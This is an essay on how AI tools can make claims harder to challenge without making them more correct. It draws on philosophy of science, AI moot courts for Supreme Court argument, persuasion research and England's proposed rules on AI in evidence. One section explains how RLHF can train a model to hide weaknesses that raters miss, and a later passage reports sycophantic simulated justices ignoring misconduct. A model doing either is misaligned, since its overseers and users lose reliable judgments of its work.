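# When AI assistance makes claims harder to challenge without making them more correct

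## Correctness, defensibility and what surviving criticism shows

AI language models can read a draft and list the objections a critic is likely to raise. A lawyer can use one this way before a hearing, and a researcher before submitting a paper. An author who sees the objections early may correct the mistakes, or may leave them in and write a better defence of them. Whoever judges the finished version often has no easy way to tell which the author did.

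Suppose an analyst drafts a report for a city's transport committee, concluding that new bus lanes cut journey times across the city by 12%. She asks an AI tool for objections and gets five. Roadworks slowed the buses during the "before" period. The "after" figures cover only six weeks. The data come from two routes, but the conclusion is about the whole city. The report makes no comparison with roads that got no bus lane. One table contains a rounding error. The analyst can go back to her data, or she can keep the draft and write a reply to each objection. Either way, the committee receives a report with a response to each of its likely questions.

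Correctness is whether a claim is true, or a piece of work sound, regardless of what any reviewer thinks. Defensibility is how likely a claim is to survive the criticism it will meet. The reviewer is whoever judges the claim, which here is the committee and in other settings may be a judge, a referee, a paid rater or another AI model. Pre-emption is answering or conceding an objection before a critic raises it. Correctness and defensibility often go together, because a correct claim is more likely to survive a competent critic. They diverge when the critic lacks time, expertise or access to the data, as most critics do. The analyst's report may be highly defensible before a tired committee and much less so before a traffic engineer, but its correctness is the same in both cases.

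### What an author can do with an objection

The analyst has roughly six options, and she can mix them.

- Correct the error. She takes the weeks with roadworks out of the baseline, and 12% becomes 5%.
- Add evidence. She obtains journey times from similar roads without bus lanes and reports the comparison.
- Narrow the claim. "Across the city" becomes "on the two routes studied".
- Reframe the weakness. Six weeks of data become "an early picture, in time for the budget".
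- Concede a minor point first. The section on limitations opens with a frank admission of the rounding slip, in the hope that readers will take the rest on trust.
- Make checking costlier. The baseline figures go into a dense forty-page appendix, where finding the roadworks takes an afternoon instead of five minutes.

Correcting the error changes the claim. Adding evidence can make the work behind the claim sounder without changing its wording, if the analyst would have reported the comparison whatever the result. If she would have reported only a favourable comparison, the new evidence strengthens the report much less than it seems to.

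Reframing a claim, conceding a minor point and making the claim harder to check change only how the reviewer receives it. A presentation-only revision makes only changes like these and leaves the methods, data and results as they were. It can still be worth making, because a reviewer may reject a correct result that the draft explains badly, and a long appendix may contain what a careful checker needs. Length and density do harm when they make an uncorrected mistake harder to find.

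Narrowing a claim can make it more likely to be true, but it also makes the claim less informative. If every route in the city got faster, then the two routes in the study got faster, but the reverse does not follow. The narrow claim therefore cannot be less probable than the broad one (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). The philosopher Karl Popper (1962) argued in *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from its imitations, that the less a statement says, the more probable it is. He concluded that scientists should not aim for high probability as such, since a statement can reach it by saying little and explaining nothing. Narrowing is the honest course for the analyst if her data support only a claim about those two routes, and it does make her report more likely to be true, but it leaves the committee's question about the whole city unanswered.

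### What an acceptance is worth

Two rates describe how well a reviewer separates correct claims from wrong ones. The true acceptance rate, *t*, is the share of correct claims that the reviewer accepts. The false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of wrong claims that the reviewer accepts. If *p* is the share of claims that are correct before anyone reviews them, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an accepted claim is correct:

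P(correct | accepted) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The top of the fraction counts the correct claims that get through, and the bottom counts everything that gets through.

Suppose a reviewer assesses 1,000 claims, half of them correct, and accepts 80% of the correct claims and 20% of the wrong ones. The reviewer accepts 400 correct claims and 100 wrong ones, so 80% of accepted claims are correct. Now suppose every author uses an AI assistant that makes any claim easier to defend, and the acceptance rates rise to 95% for correct claims and 80% for wrong ones. The reviewer then accepts 475 correct claims and 400 wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate rises from 50% to 87.5%, but only about 54% of accepted claims are correct, slightly more than the 50% that were correct before review.

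In this example, a rejected claim is wrong with probability 0.80 with or without assistance, but assistance makes rejections much rarer. Without it, the reviewer rejects 500 claims, of which 400 are wrong. With it, the reviewer rejects 125, of which 100 are wrong.

If assistance leads authors to fix their mistakes instead, *p* rises and the two acceptance rates can stay the same. With 70% of claims correct and the original rates, the reviewer accepts 560 correct claims and 60 wrong ones, so the probability that an accepted claim is correct rises to 0.90. Assistance can also raise this probability while *p* stays at its original value. If it helps only authors who are right but have explained themselves badly, raising true acceptance to 0.95 while false acceptance stays at 0.2, an accepted claim is correct with probability 0.83.

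| Case | Correct before review (*p*) | True acceptance (*t*) | False acceptance (*f*) | Claims accepted | Accepted claim is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Both rates rise | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 87.5% | 0.54 |
| More claims are correct | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 62% | 0.90 |
| Only true acceptance rises | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 57.5% | 0.83 |
| More claims are correct and both rates rise | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 90.5% | 0.73 |

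The last row is perhaps the most realistic, since an author with a list of objections will probably fix some problems and merely argue away others. More of the claims are correct than without assistance, but an accepted claim deserves less trust, because the probability that it is correct falls from 0.80 to 0.73. Of 1,000 claims, 665 correct ones and 240 wrong ones are now accepted, compared with 400 and 100 before. Whether that is worse overall depends on how much harm the wrong claims do and how valuable the correct ones are. A funder of cheap pilot studies might accept the additional errors to get more correct claims, but a drug regulator probably would not.

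Acceptance goes up in every row with assistance, so an observer cannot tell from a rise in acceptance which row describes the world. The observer can identify the row using measures computed from the two rates, provided somebody knows by other means which claims were correct.

All these figures are invented, and assistance need not change the rates this way. Much depends on whether it is harder to argue well for a false claim than for a true one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment on this question. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with an objectively correct answer, and then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for an assigned position. The researchers predicted that the model would persuade people at better than chance rates even when it argued for a false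 claim, but would succeed more often with true ones. If both predictions hold for reviewers, assistance raises both acceptance rates, and the trust that an accepted claim deserves depends on the ratio *t*/*f*. If true acceptance rises from 0.8 to 0.95, that ratio falls if false acceptance rises from 0.2 to more than about 0.24.

### Rescuing a theory and testing one

Philosophers of science have long argued over how much surviving criticism counts in a theory's favor. In 1919, as a student in Vienna, Karl Popper told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler immediately used the theory to explain the case, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory's ability to explain any case, which impressed its admirers, was its weakness. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the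 sun's gravity bends starlight by an amount that astronomers could measure during an eclipse, and a clear failure to find the effect would have refuted it.

Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that could have failed. He also saw that supporters can always escape a refutation by adding an auxiliary assumption or reinterpreting the theory. He called this a "conventionalist stratagem" and held that it saves the theory but destroys, or at least lowers, its scientific status. In his account, astrologers protect their theory in advance by making predictions too vague to fail.

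It is still useful to look for objections early. Popper described the rational attitude as free discussion of theories to find their weak spots and improve them, and an AI tool that lists five objections to a draft helps with that. The trouble can start when the author decides what to do with the list. Popper wanted people to state beforehand which observations would refute a theory. The analyst could do this by writing down, before she looks at the comparison roads, what result would make her withdraw the 12% figure.

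The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, drawing on work with Johan Braeckman, catalogued the ways in which people protect a belief. An immunizing strategy, in their definition, is an argument that someone brings in from outside a belief system to support it, and that makes the system more or less invulnerable to reasoning or evidence. When the protection belongs to the structure of the belief system itself, they speak of an epistemic defense mechanism. They distinguish five types:

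- shifting between meanings of a claim
- inferring hidden causes only after the outcome is known
- treating contrary evidence as the work of conspirators
- rejecting the standards by which critics argue
- invoking invisible factors that excuse each failure

The shifting of meanings is most relevant to narrowing. Boudry's examples include the Jehovah's Witnesses, who had predicted the Second Coming for 1873–74 and afterwards held that Christ had returned invisibly. He also discusses a two-way version of the move, which the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the "motte and bailey" after a castle with a stone tower and open land around it. The defender makes an attractive broad claim, retreats to a modest one when criticized, and returns to the broad one when the critics have gone. The analyst would be doing this if she wrote "on the two routes studied" in her limitations section and left "across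 the city" in the summary. She could answer any criticism of the summary by pointing to the limitations section, but most of the committee would remember the summary. This sort of narrowing makes the report more defensible but leaves the claim that readers take away as broad as it was.

Some protective moves are reasonable. Boudry accepts the philosopher Imre Lakatos's point that every scientific research programme surrounds its core claims with auxiliary hypotheses, which researchers revise first when predictions fail. An addition should bring some theoretical progress rather than serve only to keep the core from refutation. The analyst might say that the bus lanes work except where roadworks interfere. She learns something if she uses that idea to predict which other routes will speed up, and checks, but not if she mentions roadworks only where her results are poor.

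### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has turned Popper's idea into a requirement on tests. In *Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (2018), she argues that a claim passes a severe test only if the test was highly capable of finding the claim's flaws and found few or none. She calls it "bad evidence, no test" when a method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim, whether or not the claim was true. She illustrates this with a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes. The holes agree perfectly with the bull's-eye but don't show whether he can shoot.

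One of her real cases comes from cancer research. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins of Duke University had a model that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would help which patient, and over 100 people signed up for trials that relied on it. According to a student who raised the alarm, the developers had kept only the samples that fitted the model best in validation and had removed more than half of the originals. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, applied the same methods but kept the training data separate from the test data, the model predicted no better than chance. Potti replied that they had not used his method, which was a response to the objection but did not make the model's predictions more accurate.

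The requirement applies fairly directly to review. When the false acceptance rate is 0.2, a wrong claim would have failed with probability 0.8, so review is a reasonably severe test. If AI assistance raises the false acceptance rate to 0.8, that probability falls to 0.2, and acceptance becomes poor evidence that the claim is correct, even if the same reviewer reads just as carefully.

What the author did with the objections also matters. If the analyst rechecks her baseline because the tool flagged the roadworks, and would have dropped the 12% figure if it hadn't held up, her claim has been tested before the committee sees it, and nothing is lost if the committee doesn't ask about the roadworks. If she rewords the passage so that nobody thinks to ask, the claim is never tested on that point, yet the committee's silence looks the same.

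Severity concerns particular errors, and an overall acceptance rate can hide a kind of error that goes undetected. Under Mayo's rule, there is evidence that an error is absent to the extent that a procedure very capable of detecting it finds nothing. The analyst's tool found five problems. Its failure to report a sixth is reassuring only if it would probably have detected the sixth. Mayo (2025) also points out in *Severe Testing*, against one reading of Popper, that an honest effort to find flaws is not enough to show that they are absent.

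Severity and the Bayesian formula answer different questions, though a rise in false acceptance is bad on either view. Mayo intends severity to measure how well someone has probed a claim, which she distinguishes sharply from how probable the claim is. In the table row where *p* rises to 0.7 and the rates stay fixed, an accepted claim is likelier to be correct, though the review has tested it no more severely. *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests* (Mayo and Morey, 2017) goes further and rejects calculations of this kind for judging statistical tests. Reformers had treated significance tests like medical screening, with a base rate of true hypotheses and a probability that a positive result is right. Mayo and Morey reply that these figures are irrelevant to evaluating the tests and distract from the evidence. Their objection has force for someone weighing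 one hypothesis, who may have no sensible way to say which population of claims it came from, but less for an editor, a court or a developer who receives accepted claims in bulk and wants to know how many are wrong.

Some Bayesians deny that severity should matter once the data are in. They defend the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence data provide about competing hypotheses lies in how probable each hypothesis makes those data. On this view, it makes no difference whether a researcher stated a hypothesis in advance or built it afterwards to fit. Mayo objects that a claim can then count as strongly supported even though nobody has done much to rule out its flaws. The dispute matters less when the only datum is the reviewer's verdict, because a Bayesian who knows that the analyst had help will factor in the higher false acceptance rate and discount the acceptance accordingly.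 The disagreement returns when the reviewer examines the data in the report and asks whether it matters that the analyst settled on her conclusion after seeing them.

### Reviewers in the training of language models

When the author is a language model, reviewers' judgments can also be part of its training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards outputs that people rate highly. Usually, paid raters first compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each answer, so that the preferred answer tends to get the higher score. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring kinds of answer more often. Developers use a reward model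 because people could not rate the enormous number of answers in this stage. They commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model, because the reward model's scores become less reliable on text unlike anything the raters saw.

Raters are reviewers in the sense used here, and a reward model is trained to imitate them. Training a language model against it raises predicted approval, and rewards correctness only so far as raters recognise it and the reward model has learned to do the same. When a rater can check an answer in a minute, approval and correctness will mostly coincide, and training should make the model more accurate. On a long legal argument or an unfamiliar piece of code, a wrong answer that looks right may score as well as a correct one, in which case training does not favour the correct one.

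Boudry notes that people can protect a belief from criticism without intending to. Training can likewise teach a model to do this without anyone planning it. The analyst had to choose between redoing her baseline and burying it in an appendix, but a model trained only on scores will bury the baseline more often if that scores higher.

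## Rehearsing a Supreme Court argument with AI

Lawyers were collecting objections in advance long before they had AI. Before an appeal hearing, many hold a moot court, a rehearsal in which colleagues play the judges and ask the hardest questions they can. Wealthy clients sometimes pay former judges to take part. Other lawyers make do with much less. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) mentions a civil-rights lawyer who practised aloud in front of a mirror, turning over question cards at random.

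### The tariffs case

In November 2025, Neal Katyal argued before the US Supreme Court that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not allow President Trump to impose tariffs on nearly every country. Katyal, a partner at the law firm Milbank, had already argued more than 50 cases there. The court ruled 6–3 against the tariffs in February 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Neal Katyal draws criticism over TED Talk revealing AI use*.

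In a TED talk released that May, Katyal credited four coaches. Three were people who helped him with nerves, improvisation and meditation. The fourth was an AI system he had spent a year building with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. He said he had trained it on every question a justice had asked in 25 years and on everything the justices had written.

The law professor Josh Blackman went through the talk's transcript almost line by line in Reason's *Let's Talk about Neal Katyal's TED Talk*. Katyal said the system predicted that Justice Gorsuch would ask about the taxing power, that Justice Kavanaugh would ask how tariffs differ from embargoes, and that Justice Barrett would worry about refunds. He said it produced Barrett's question about licence fees "almost verbatim" a month ahead, and suggested an "escape route" that would let Chief Justice Roberts vote against the president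 and still protect the court as an institution. Katyal also said that Barrett asked one question the system had not predicted, and that he would have lost if he had just repeated its output.

Blackman was unimpressed by the AI's correct predictions. He pointed out that the entire case was about the taxing power, so a question on it was hardly a surprise. He also noted that Katyal stumbled over the licence question, asking Barrett to repeat it and then backtracking, even though Katyal had known for a month that it might come. When Gorsuch asked about the constitutional clause on trade with Indian tribes, Katyal replied that he didn't know that he had a position. Blackman had already complained in November, before he knew about the AI, that Katyal's answers were rehearsed and unresponsive.

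Greil (2026), a University of Texas law professor who has built a similar tool, compared the date of the licence prediction with the dates of documents in the case. A month before the argument, about 5 October, the appeals court had already discussed the licence point in its opinion, and the government had responded to it in a brief filed on 19 September. Anyone who had read those two documents could have expected the question without studying 25 years of transcripts. It would be impressive if the system had found the point without them, but Katyal did not say which documents the system had used. Forms of the word "license" came up over a hundred times in the argument, and several justices pursued the subject.

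Greil also asked how the system worked. He estimates that 25 years of opinions and transcripts come to about 120 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, and most models can handle no more than a million at once. One solution is retrieval, in which software searches the archive for passages similar to the question and adds them to the model's input. Retrieval is good at finding an example of Barrett asking about licences, but a simple version doesn't show how typical that example is. Another is fine-tuning, in which engineers adjust the model itself using thousands of sample questions. "Trained" suggests fine-tuning to most listeners, but Katyal did not explain which method he used.

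The biggest gap is that Katyal showed a few successful predictions but not how many the system had made in all. He says a lawyer faces about 50 questions in half an hour. Matching 40 of those with a list of 60 would be remarkable, but a list of 3,000 that matched the same 40 would leave the lawyer with much the same work as before. Greil also wanted to know whether the AI predicted anything that none of the human mooters did.

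### What the win is evidence of

Blackman reports that betting markets had favoured the challengers by two to one, and Lat (2026), in *Supremely Cringe*, says that most commentators expected the government to lose even before the argument. The win is therefore weak evidence about anything the lawyer did. Suppose the AI preparation would have raised the chance of winning from 67% to 75% if it worked, and left it at 67% if it didn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that it worked should raise that to about 53% on hearing that Katyal won (0.75 / (0.75 + 0.67)).

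Seeing the same case argued by a different lawyer, or by Katyal without AI, would show whether the AI affected the outcome. A different lawyer nearly did argue it. Bloomberg Government's *Katyal’s Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback* (2026) recounts that Katyal got the argument by winning a coin flip against Pratik Shah, who represented other challengers. Shah's team had already won in a federal trial court, and Greil found that the chief justice's opinion closely followed that court's reasoning, so the winning argument had persuaded a judge well before the hearing. Mitu Gulati, a law professor who studies the court, told Bloomberg that it was hard to imagine that the oral argument had changed anyone's vote. The AI may still have saved Katyal from worse answers.

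The win shows that Katyal's side was legally right in one sense, because the Supreme Court's reading of a statute binds everyone else. But lawyers also speak of the Court deciding a case wrongly, and three justices thought it did so here. Correctness in that second sense depends on the text of the 1977 law and on earlier cases, and Katyal's preparation changed neither. A reader who wants to know whether the majority was right has to assess its reasons, not how well anyone rehearsed.

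The better defence of these tools is that they could help lawyers who, unlike Katyal, can't have any rehearsal they want. Xiao Wang, who runs a Supreme Court clinic at the University of Virginia, told Law360's *Shhh, What AI?* that lawyers in lower courts often have little experience of oral argument and rarely get a moot. A language model could give them one, although Wang accepts that prediction is harder where the judges vary from case to case. Greil also concedes that a tool that predicts only what every human mooter would have predicted is still valuable to someone who has no human mooters. Harvey has announced that it will offer its moot tool to law schools first. The value of this practice to lawyers and students would depend on the quality of the questions.

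### Simulating the justices

Zhang and colleagues set out to measure that quality. They divided transcripts from 62 recent Supreme Court cases into 168 sections, each covering one lawyer's turn at the podium. A simulator received the facts of the case, the legal question, the transcript up to some point and the name of the justice who spoke next, and had to produce what that justice would say. Some simulators were ordinary language models told to play a justice. Others were agents that could take up to ten steps and search the case documents or look up the justice's voting record before answering.

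Because there is no single right question for a justice to ask, the researchers evaluated the simulators on realism and usefulness for training, using 20 measures in all, rather than only comparing each output with the transcript. To assess realism, law students and graduate researchers compared pairs of responses, some of them real, and chose the more realistic. The researchers also rewrote the advocate's last remark so that any real justice would object to it, making him rude, having him bait the justice politically, or having him abandon his own side's argument. The measures of usefulness covered the legal issues raised, the variety of questions, the detection of flawed reasoning, and the toughness of the tone.

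In paired comparisons of how real the remarks seemed, the best simulator had a win rate of 56%, counting ties as half, while the justices' actual words had 41%. The researchers warn against concluding that the models ask better questions than the justices, because the models probed the argument at every turn, while real justices sometimes make procedural remarks.

On legal issues, the result depended heavily on how success was defined. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the issues the justices raised, but when a question had to address every part of an issue to count, the best simulator managed 41%. In one tax case, the issue was whether decisions by an appeals office bind the tax authority or are informal and have no later effect. A simulated question about why a taxpayer could not appeal such a decision counted under the loose definition but not the strict one. In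 a *Facts & Fictions* post about Katyal's talk, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) say that the loose score lends his claims some support, while the strict one fits Blackman's complaint that many outputs were only on the same topic as the real questions.

Even the loose score comes from many attempts. Each simulator generated questions for all nine justices, three times, in response to each opening statement, and the researchers measured what share of the real issues appeared anywhere among those questions. This measure rewards additional questions and does not penalise irrelevant ones, so it does not answer Greil's question about misses.

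The simulators did worst on the rewritten remarks. The best ones objected to rudeness less than 40% of the time, and to political baiting or an advocate switching sides less than 10% of the time. In one test the advocate joked that everyone should wear fedoras and smoke cigars in court, and the simulated justice went straight on to the wording of a procedural rule. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human ratings to go along with the user. Yet the same simulators asked more combative questions on average than real justices, so a lawyer could easily believe that a harsh session had been thorough.

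The best simulators caught more than 80% of planted errors in seven of ten categories, but all of the simulators struggled with errors about numbers and samples. The bus-lane report that generalised from two routes to a whole city contains an error of this kind. In Mayo's terms, a session with no questions about the sample is poor evidence that the sample is sound. The tested models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are much older than those lawyers can use now, and newer ones may do better.

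Zhang and colleagues measured the questions, not what lawyers did with them, and they say they have no data on whether practice improves real advocates. None of the people who judged realism had argued an appeal. Even if practising this way does make lawyers better advocates, courts would not necessarily decide more cases correctly, and that would need to be studied separately.

### Attacking the draft

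A simulator that imitates Justice Barrett helps a lawyer prepare for her questions, while a tool designed by Larissa Meredith-Flister, a London solicitor, helps a lawyer prepare for the other side's arguments. Legal Futures' *Solicitor builds AI adversary designed to dismantle legal arguments* describes her Opposing Counsel Review, a free set of instructions for general AI assistants. The lawyer supplies a draft argument or a witness statement and answers some questions about the case. The assistant then identifies the opponent's best line of attack, tests the reasoning, lists gaps in the evidence and describes how a sceptical judge would react. It finishes with three to five points for the lawyer to make in court.

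Her example is a claim that a company with 60% of a market abused its position through exclusive deals with retailers. The tool would flag that the draft never defines the market, that a broader definition might make the company look much less dominant, and that the draft has no economic evidence that the deals shut rivals out. These are faults in the claim itself, and they would matter whichever judge heard the case. If the lawyer commissions an economic analysis, and is ready to drop the claim if the results contradict it, the case that reaches the tribunal is more likely to be sound. If she instead picks the narrowest definition of the market that she can defend, the claim becomes harder to attack but no more likely to be correct.

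Meredith-Flister says the point is to fix a weakness before the other side sees it, and "fix" covers both responses. In *Six Secrets to Using Gen AI as Your Mock Courtroom*, the American trial lawyer James Yoon (2025) mentions both in one sentence, saying that AI helps lawyers shore up weak points and frame the issues in their client's favour. This is normal for an advocate, whose job is to present one side. Rewriting a witness statement to survive attack is more troubling, because witnesses are supposed to say what they remember. England's proposed rules on AI in evidence deal with that separately.

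### Raising the weakness first

When lawyers know that a damaging fact will come out, they often reveal it themselves, a tactic psychologists call stealing thunder. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested it in two simulated jury trials. In the first, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial. One version left out damaging evidence about the defendant, one had the prosecutor bring it up, and one had the defence bring it up first. The evidence did less harm when the defence had raised it.

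This comparison cleanly separates defensibility from correctness. The second and third versions contained the same damaging fact and differed only in who raised it and when, so the defendant was equally likely to be guilty in both. This doesn't show that the tactic made the jurors less accurate. They may have given the evidence too much weight when the prosecutor sprang it on them, and an invented trial has no true verdict to check against.

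*Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that the tactic swayed mock jurors even when the lawyer did not play down the evidence while revealing it. The evidence in these trials was incriminating, so the effect is not confined to minor weaknesses. But the experiments varied who disclosed the evidence and how, not how serious it was, so they don't show how much the benefit shrinks as the weakness gets worse. A fact serious enough to lose the case will presumably lose it no matter who mentions it first.

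Other research compares one-sided messages with messages that mention objections. Allen (1991), in *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, pooled earlier experiments and found a consistent order. Messages that raised and refuted an objection were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages and then by messages that raised an objection without refuting it. An experiment with 17 messages, *Testing a model of message sidedness*, found the same order.

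Daniel O'Keefe (1999) later combined 107 studies with 20,111 participants, by the count in PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. Outside advertising, refuting an objection made a message more credible and more persuasive than leaving it out. Mentioning an objection without answering it made a message less persuasive and didn't significantly improve its credibility. This suggests that an analyst who admits a rounding error to make readers trust the rest may not gain their trust, and may be less persuasive. In advertisements, mentioning an objection without answering it did improve credibility, but not persuasiveness.

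O'Keefe's result seems to conflict with the mock trials, where disclosure helped even without any playing down, because the studies compared disclosure with different alternatives. In the mock trials, the prosecutor raised the evidence if the defence didn't, while in the research on messages, usually nobody raised the objection if the message left it out. Admitting a weakness therefore helps if the audience is going to hear about it anyway.

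A tool that predicts questions can help a lawyer decide which weaknesses to disclose. Suppose a weakness does *D* damage to her case if the opponent reveals it, a smaller amount *d* if she reveals it herself, and none if it never comes up. If the opponent will raise it with probability *q*, silence does *qD* damage on average, so disclosure is the better tactic only when *q* is greater than *d*/*D*. With *D* at 10 and *d* at 6, she should disclose weaknesses that have more than a 60% chance of coming up and keep quiet about the others. Better predictions let her do this more precisely, so the court hears her frankly admit the problems it would have found anyway but not the ones it would have missed. Professional rules limit this silence, for instance by requiring American lawyers to disclose directly contrary precedent from a higher court.

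None of these effects is large or dependable. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of choices like this one, including whether to mention the other side. The typical average effect was a correlation of about 0.10. If half the audience is persuaded overall, that means roughly 55% are persuaded with the better choice and 45% with the worse one. The expected range for a new study included negative values, so the choice that works better on average could be less persuasive in a particular case.

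### Does the other side cancel it out?

In the adversarial courts of the United States and England, each side presents its case as strongly as it can to a neutral judge. In theory, this protects against a lawyer who uses AI to make a bad claim look good, because the opposing lawyer has every reason to show what is wrong with it. Some proposals to train AI models by having them debate one another rest on a similar hope.

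The argument works best when both sides have good tools. If one lawyer's AI helps her hide a weakness, the other lawyer's AI can help find it, and the court may hear about mistakes that neither lawyer would have found alone. Accuracy could then rise even though both lawyers wanted only to win. But the opponent needs access to the relevant facts, and AI can't produce a document that the other side has kept to itself. The two sides' tools also need to miss different things. If both lawyers' models overlook bad samples, a bad sample can go unnoticed in both preparations and reach a judge who isn't looking for it either.

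When only one side has the tool, the damage may not appear in the court's overall accuracy. Suppose a rich party and a poor party have 100 disputes, each is in the right in 50 of them, and the court decides 80 correctly, with ten mistakes in favour of each party. If only the rich party then gets a tool that raises its chance of winning any case by ten percentage points, it wins 45 of the 50 cases it should win and 15 of the 50 it should lose. The court still decides 80 cases correctly, but 15 of its 20 mistakes now go against the poor party, up from ten.

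The figures are invented, but the imbalance is a realistic worry. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* (2026) points out that large firms can spread the cost of AI over many kinds of work, and that courts have no comparable budget. Advocates also have far more material on the justices than the justices have on them. A justice may hear 70 cases a term for over two decades, all on the public record, while most Supreme Court advocates argue between five and twenty cases in a career. Justice Barrett has said she does not use generative AI because it would be insecure. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Law360 that judges and clerks could use the same tools to find better questions, which would help the court directly, whatever the parties can afford.

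The argument about access is most convincing here, because free tools for lawyers without moots would reduce the imbalance. In the example, if the poor party gets the same ten points, the mistakes go back to ten on each side. But if wealthy firms always have a better version, the gap may stay about the same.

Sometimes rehearsing with AI convinces a lawyer that one of her arguments is hopeless, and she drops it. The court then has one less wrong claim to consider, and her opponent doesn't have to answer it. This is probably the clearest way that partisan preparation improves accuracy, but it can't be seen in a record of who won.

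Settlement is harder to assess. Gulati told Law360 that if AI predicted from a panel's past opinions that he would lose by two votes to one, he would settle. That may well be sensible for the client, who avoids the cost of losing. But the prediction is about how three particular judges will vote, so a party with the better legal case but unsympathetic judges would get the same advice as a party with a bad case. As these predictions improve, lopsided cases should settle more often, leaving courts with the close ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a classic model by the legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein, in which this kind of selection pushes the success rate of cases that reach court towards 50%. The rate could stay near 50% however much or little AI had improved the arguments.

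## England's proposed rules on AI in witness and expert evidence

A lawyer can use the same AI tool to prepare for a judge's questions and to rewrite what a witness remembers. The Civil Justice Council, which advises ministers and judges on civil procedure in England and Wales, wants the courts to treat these two uses differently. Lawyers could use AI on their arguments without declaring it, as long as a named lawyer takes responsibility for the document. Witnesses would have to declare that AI had not shaped the substance of their evidence, and experts would have to disclose any use of AI that had shaped theirs.

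The Civil Justice Council decided in January 2025 to set up a working group on the subject, according to its project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. The group, chaired by the judge Sir Colin Birss, published an interim report on 17 February 2026 and a final report with 15 recommendations on 29 October. By 1 December the recommendations were with the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for the civil courts, according to the barrister John Keers in *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland’s new AI Practice Direction*. The proposed declarations are not compulsory in England and Wales until the committee acts.

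### From the interim report to the final one

The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, sorts documents largely by whose words they contain. A statement of case sets out what a party claims, and a skeleton argument summarises its legal reasoning before a hearing. Lawyers write both, and their professional duties already forbid them to mislead the court. A witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, although a solicitor usually prepares it.

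| | Interim report (February 2026) | Final report (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of case and skeleton arguments | No AI declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | No AI declaration; lawyers' existing duties apply |
| Witness statements | For trial statements, a declaration that AI has not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence | A declaration by any witness of fact that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substantive content |
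| Expert reports | The expert explains any use beyond administrative tasks and names the tools | The expert declares any use that generated or influenced the substantive content, in enough detail for others to test the evidence |
| Permission to use AI | A rule on applying to the court might help | Parties need not apply |

The wording for witnesses changed the most. The interim version listed changes that AI might make to a sentence, in either direction, so using a tool that made a sure witness sound doubtful would also have broken the rule. The final version is based on the outcome. The working group stressed that its concern was the result of using AI and not the tool, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Under both versions, a program could correct a witness's spelling but not suggest an extra fact. Light rephrasing that keeps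 the meaning would have failed under the interim wording but may pass under the final one.

The final report also changed who would make the declaration in most civil trials, from the lawyer in the interim report to the witness. The witness knows what she remembers, but she may not know what software her solicitor used. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, adds that the final report recommends no new rules for statements that lawyers prepare and sign themselves, which often deal with procedure, such as why a party missed a deadline. A lawyer who gives evidence as a witness of fact would still have to make the declaration.

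Most of the other recommendations concern guidance. The committee would write a practice direction, a document that supplements the court rules, to bring together existing law on lawyers' responsibility for AI output and the penalties for misusing it. Regulators would consider joint guidance and cover AI in professional training. The Council and the committee would urgently consider guidance for people who represent themselves. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the working group rejected a general duty on lawyers to name the AI tools they use. The interim report had warned that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software.

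### Why arguments and evidence differ

A legal argument can be assessed without knowing who or what composed it. If a lawyer uses AI to improve her reading of a statute, the judge can still read the statute, and the opposing lawyer can still point to cases that contradict her. Rehearsing against a simulated judge doesn't remove either check. But the checks take time, and they work badly if lawyers cite cases that AI has invented. In *Ayinde*, a 2025 decision on false citations, the senior judge Dame Victoria Sharp said that the courts have to be able to rely "without question" on the integrity of those who appear before them. The Council's plan for arguments therefore relies heavily on a named lawyer, whom the court can order to pay costs or refer to a regulator.

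A witness's account of what she saw can't be checked in the same way, because her memory is often the only source. The court learns about that memory partly from how she describes it. In English civil trials, her written statement normally replaces the answers she would once have given to her own lawyer's questions, so the judge may hear her speak at length only under cross-examination. If someone else has chosen the words in her statement, the cross-examiner starts with a misleading picture of what she remembers.

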